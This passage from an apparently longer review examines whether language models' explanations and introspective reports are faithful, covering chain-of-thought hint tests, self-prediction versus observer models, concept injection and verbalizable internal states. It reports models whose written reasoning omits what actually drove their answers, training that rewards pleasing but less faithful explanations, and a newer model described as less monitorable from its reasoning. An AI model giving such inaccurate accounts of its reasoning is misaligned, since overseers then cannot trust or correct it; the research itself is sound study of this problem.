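These were models from 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that people are less able to detect what it is doing from its reasoning.

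Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can include everything that affected an answer. To test this, they had models answer the same questions many times and checked whether at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. When one small model was given the professor hint, at least one of its 16 explanations mentioned it in nearly 90 per cent of cases.

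This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one explanation. If each explanation had only a 13 per cent chance of naming the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89). For two less conspicuous hints, extra attempts hardly raised the rate in the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava take this difference between hints as evidence that they are not just counting chance mentions, but the rate would also stay low after 16 attempts if each explanation had a very low chance of mentioning the hint.

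Their other argument is stronger. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If the researchers leave out the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote with it, and the probability rises to 0.35, the reasoning has added 0.25. If they keep the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the probability is 0.30, the hint has directly added 0.20.

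Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint affected answers through the reasoning in all three of the small models they studied most closely, even when the reasoning did not mention the professor. Such a model is like Sylvia, who did choose her stockings for their brightness but did not know why they looked bright.

This shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it accurately reported why the model chose that answer. An argument that the model built to fit the professor's answer would also push it towards that answer. In addition, the program that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31 per cent of them. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

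### Explanations learned from people

People who confabulate believe the explanations they give. It is unclear what such sincerity would mean for a model, so we can't conclude that models confabulate just as people do. When a hint appears in a model's reasoning but not in its reply, the information was available, so the omission is not evidence that the model lacked access to it.

The comparison with observers also works differently for language models. Nisbett and Wilson took agreement between subjects and strangers as a sign of shared causal theories. A model learns to explain from text that people wrote, including their mistakes, so its explanations should sound like ours even where its computation is nothing like ours. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the 1977 paper and the face experiment for a modest version of this point, that coherence does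 not make a report accurate.

Training can make this problem worse by rewarding explanations for how they read. Developers often use reward models, programs that score a model's replies, typically by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with them makes replies less faithful, which may help explain why models without reasoning training did so badly in their test. People also learn which explanations others like to hear, but training directly adjusts a model to produce more of them.

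Models are easier to check than people in one respect, because researchers can test the explanation itself as well as the hint. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this. Researchers can ask a model to list the words that decided its answer, then delete those words and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask it to rewrite the text so that its answer should change, then give it the new version and see whether it does.

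*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such rewriting on film reviews and other texts. When the prompt told models to first pick out words that looked like evidence, their edits became smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful to what had driven the models' decisions. Someone who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

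## Can a model describe itself better than an observer can?

A model that explains itself correctly may only be repeating what it learned from its training text. For example, a chatbot can truthfully say that it is a language model because its developers trained it to say so. To test whether a model knows more about itself than this, researchers compare its self-descriptions with an observer's descriptions of it, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed doing for people. The observer is usually a second model that learns from examples of the first one's behaviour. If the first model still describes itself better, it may have what researchers call privileged access, meaning that it uses information its behaviour doesn't reveal.

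This comparison is fairer than the human version in one way, because researchers can train both models on the same thousands of examples. It tests what information a model can use and doesn't show whether the model is conscious.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked what the second letter of its answer would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

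At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. On new sets of prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained other models on the same number of examples about the model being predicted.

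| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether pressure such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers less accurately than Llama did, and lack of ability does not explain this, since GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples would not have helped either, because its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000.

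Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent. The predictions had changed with the behaviour, which suggests that they depend on whatever produces the answers and are not just a memorised description.

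Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then picks out the letter. This would explain why models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Clara could predict her lunch in a similar way, by imagining the menu and noticing that she wants soup. But she would not learn from this that the photograph had made her want it. The last row of the table is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's question because it is about what would influence an answer. The model had no advantage over the observer there.

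### Comparing a model with its near twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out a problem with this comparison. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model may be better at predicting models that resemble it. Since every model resembles itself most closely, it would then seem to have privileged access even if it had none.

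Song and colleagues compared 21 openly available models, some of them nearly identical. One experiment used pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so the researchers could measure directly which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English, then checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched other models' probabilities.

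A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, the answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. They found the same when they asked models which of two words better continued a text.

Including near twins makes the test stricter, but it can also hide self-knowledge. If two models have almost the same probabilities, one that reported its own perfectly would also describe its twin's almost perfectly. The models' answers also matched their own probabilities only weakly, with correlations that never exceeded .25 in the grammar experiment, and this is stronger evidence against self-knowledge. The correlations may be low partly because a sentence can be improbable but grammatical. A model may assign a sentence a low probability because it contains a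 rare word, and rightly ignore this when asked about grammar. This explanation is less convincing for the experiment on continuing a text.

Song and colleagues did not give their models the training that Binder and colleagues used, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before that training. Training very similar models to predict each other would be informative.

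### Weights that common sense cannot supply

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled out general knowledge in another way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary agents, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew the weight he gave each feature at random from −100 to 100, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 of his choices but never the weights.

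When the models made new choices as these agents, the weights that best fitted their choices correlated .84 and .87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how much weight they were giving each feature. They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half.

| Whose reports | Correlation with fitted weights, GPT-4o | Correlation with fitted weights, GPT-4o-mini |
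|---|---|---|
| The original model, which had not seen the agents' choices | .10 | −.01 |
| The model trained on choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

The original models' failure shows that common sense was not enough to guess the tastes. The trained models could not have looked back at their choices either, because they had made them in other conversations. But the original models are weak observers because they had seen none of the choices, whereas the human observers in the study of homes and films saw 100.

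The trained model may also have learned a description of Macbeth from his 50 choices, as a reader learns what a character in a novel is like. It could then report his weights correctly without drawing on the process it used to choose for him. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that training the models to use the weights also trained them to report the weights. They take no position on whether the models introspected.

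Training on correct reports also helped with 100 new agents, whose preferences the researchers had not set. For example, GPT-4o had to judge for itself which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. So the training did more than teach the models to recite the weights of particular agents.

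It is less clear that the training gave the models better access to their own decisions. The new agents' preferences came from the model's general beliefs, so another model with similar beliefs might have guessed them. Training may also have taught the models to turn a vague preference into a number between −100 and 100. To test this, researchers would need to train another model the same way and ask it to guess the first model's preference weights.

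### When observers get the same training

Several later studies trained an observer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested three kinds of explanation that researchers can check by experiment, including what an internal feature represents and how removing part of the input would affect the output. After training, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. But observers did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining, so the advantage may partly come from similarity, as Song and colleagues had warned.

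Studies of how models behave have found less support for privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how changing a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each was trained on data either about itself or about the other model. Training helped a great deal, but a model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

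*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. A model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour. In both studies, training seems to have mainly taught models things about behaviour that an observer could learn equally well.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached a different conclusion by testing how much explanations helped another model predict what the explained model would do. A model's explanations of itself helped more than those from an outside model that had seen only the explained model's inputs and outputs, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models could also consult their own written reasoning, which might explain their advantage, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without producing such reasoning.

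This is good evidence that a model's explanations can contain something specific to that model. However, the outside explanations came from different model families, so similarity could again be part of the reason.

When models describe their behaviour more broadly, their descriptions seem to include little that is specific to them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared self-descriptions by 12 models with what one would expect from the behaviour of other models, and concluded that the descriptions were generic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, mentions an experiment on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models were no better at predicting their own temperature than that of other models. These models may be describing themselves by what is usually true of their kind, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

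*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains a newer technique that makes it easier to tell whether a description depends on the particular model. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a model to behave in different ways, and train an "introspection adapter", a small added component, to make each copy describe what it has learned. They then attach the adapter to a copy that was not used to train it.

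The adapter and the question are the same for every copy, so if the descriptions differ from copy to copy and are accurate, the information must come from the copies. But an observer who studied a copy's behaviour might describe it equally well, so *Introspection Adapters* (2026) leaves to future work the test of whether this is introspection in the strict sense.

### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested more directly whether a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it. He recorded the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models just before they answered requests such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. He then told a model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected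 thought and what the thought was about.

When a concept was injected at the best strength and location in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Its claims to have noticed an injection are therefore probably right, but it misses so many that a report of noticing nothing is only weak evidence that there was no injection.

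Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected concept. If the model had mentioned the concept first, it might have noticed that it was writing about dust for no apparent reason and inferred the injection from that. An observer reading the conversation would have had no such clue when the model reported the injection. The injections did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

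In one of the failures, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". The concept had affected the model's wording but not its answer. The model also did much worse when he did not tell it about injections and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 replies then suggested that it had noticed the concept.

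Even a correct report can contain guesses. Claude sometimes reported that an injected thought felt intense or out of place, and Lindsey could not check this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". So a model's claim to have noticed something may depend on its internal state even if its account of what it noticed is confabulated.

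Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, had a rate of correct detections no higher than their rate of false alarms. It is unclear whether the later training created this ability or only made the models more willing to use it.

Naming a planted concept identifies a mental content but does not explain a judgment. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report causes. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional.

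The model had evidently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to say the word. Its claim was still false, because Lindsey had put the word there. Carruthers thinks people do much the same when they infer what they have decided from the thoughts they had. A report can therefore depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about what that state caused.

Training can create the opposite problem, an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tuned models to report simple signals in their own activity, which researchers can alter to check whether the reports change with them. The paper presents this as evidence that training can produce introspection with a causal basis. But it did not train another model to predict the same reports, so it leaves open whether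 the models had privileged access.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) examines which internal states a model can report. For each word, the researchers found the pattern of activity that tends to make the model say it, immediately or later. They averaged over 1,000 passages of text so that the pattern would not depend on any one context.

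Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby", so its answer depended on the pattern.

These patterns can also represent steps in the model's reasoning. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps gave the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 similar problems. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that models can explain their reasoning, because some of the steps exist in a form that the model can put into words. However, the researchers did not ask the model how it had reached its answers.

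Word patterns typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a model's whole pattern of activity for a concept. Yet when the researchers swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped everything else.

A model's reports can also differ from what guides its behaviour. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and gave Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers to such questions and had almost no effect on the continuations.

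Without the swap, the model would have said "Spanish" and written Spanish, and its report would have seemed correct. An observer who only compared the report with the behaviour could not have discovered that the two depended on different internal states.

The researchers found something similar when a model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no number appeared among its active word patterns. When they asked the model how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines.

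The tests of language and line width used only 8 and 11 passages, and the method can miss concepts that the model's vocabulary splits into several pieces. Even so, they show how a model can answer correctly without reporting on the process that guided its behaviour. In the line-width test, for example, the model seems to have put the line's length into words only because somebody asked for it.
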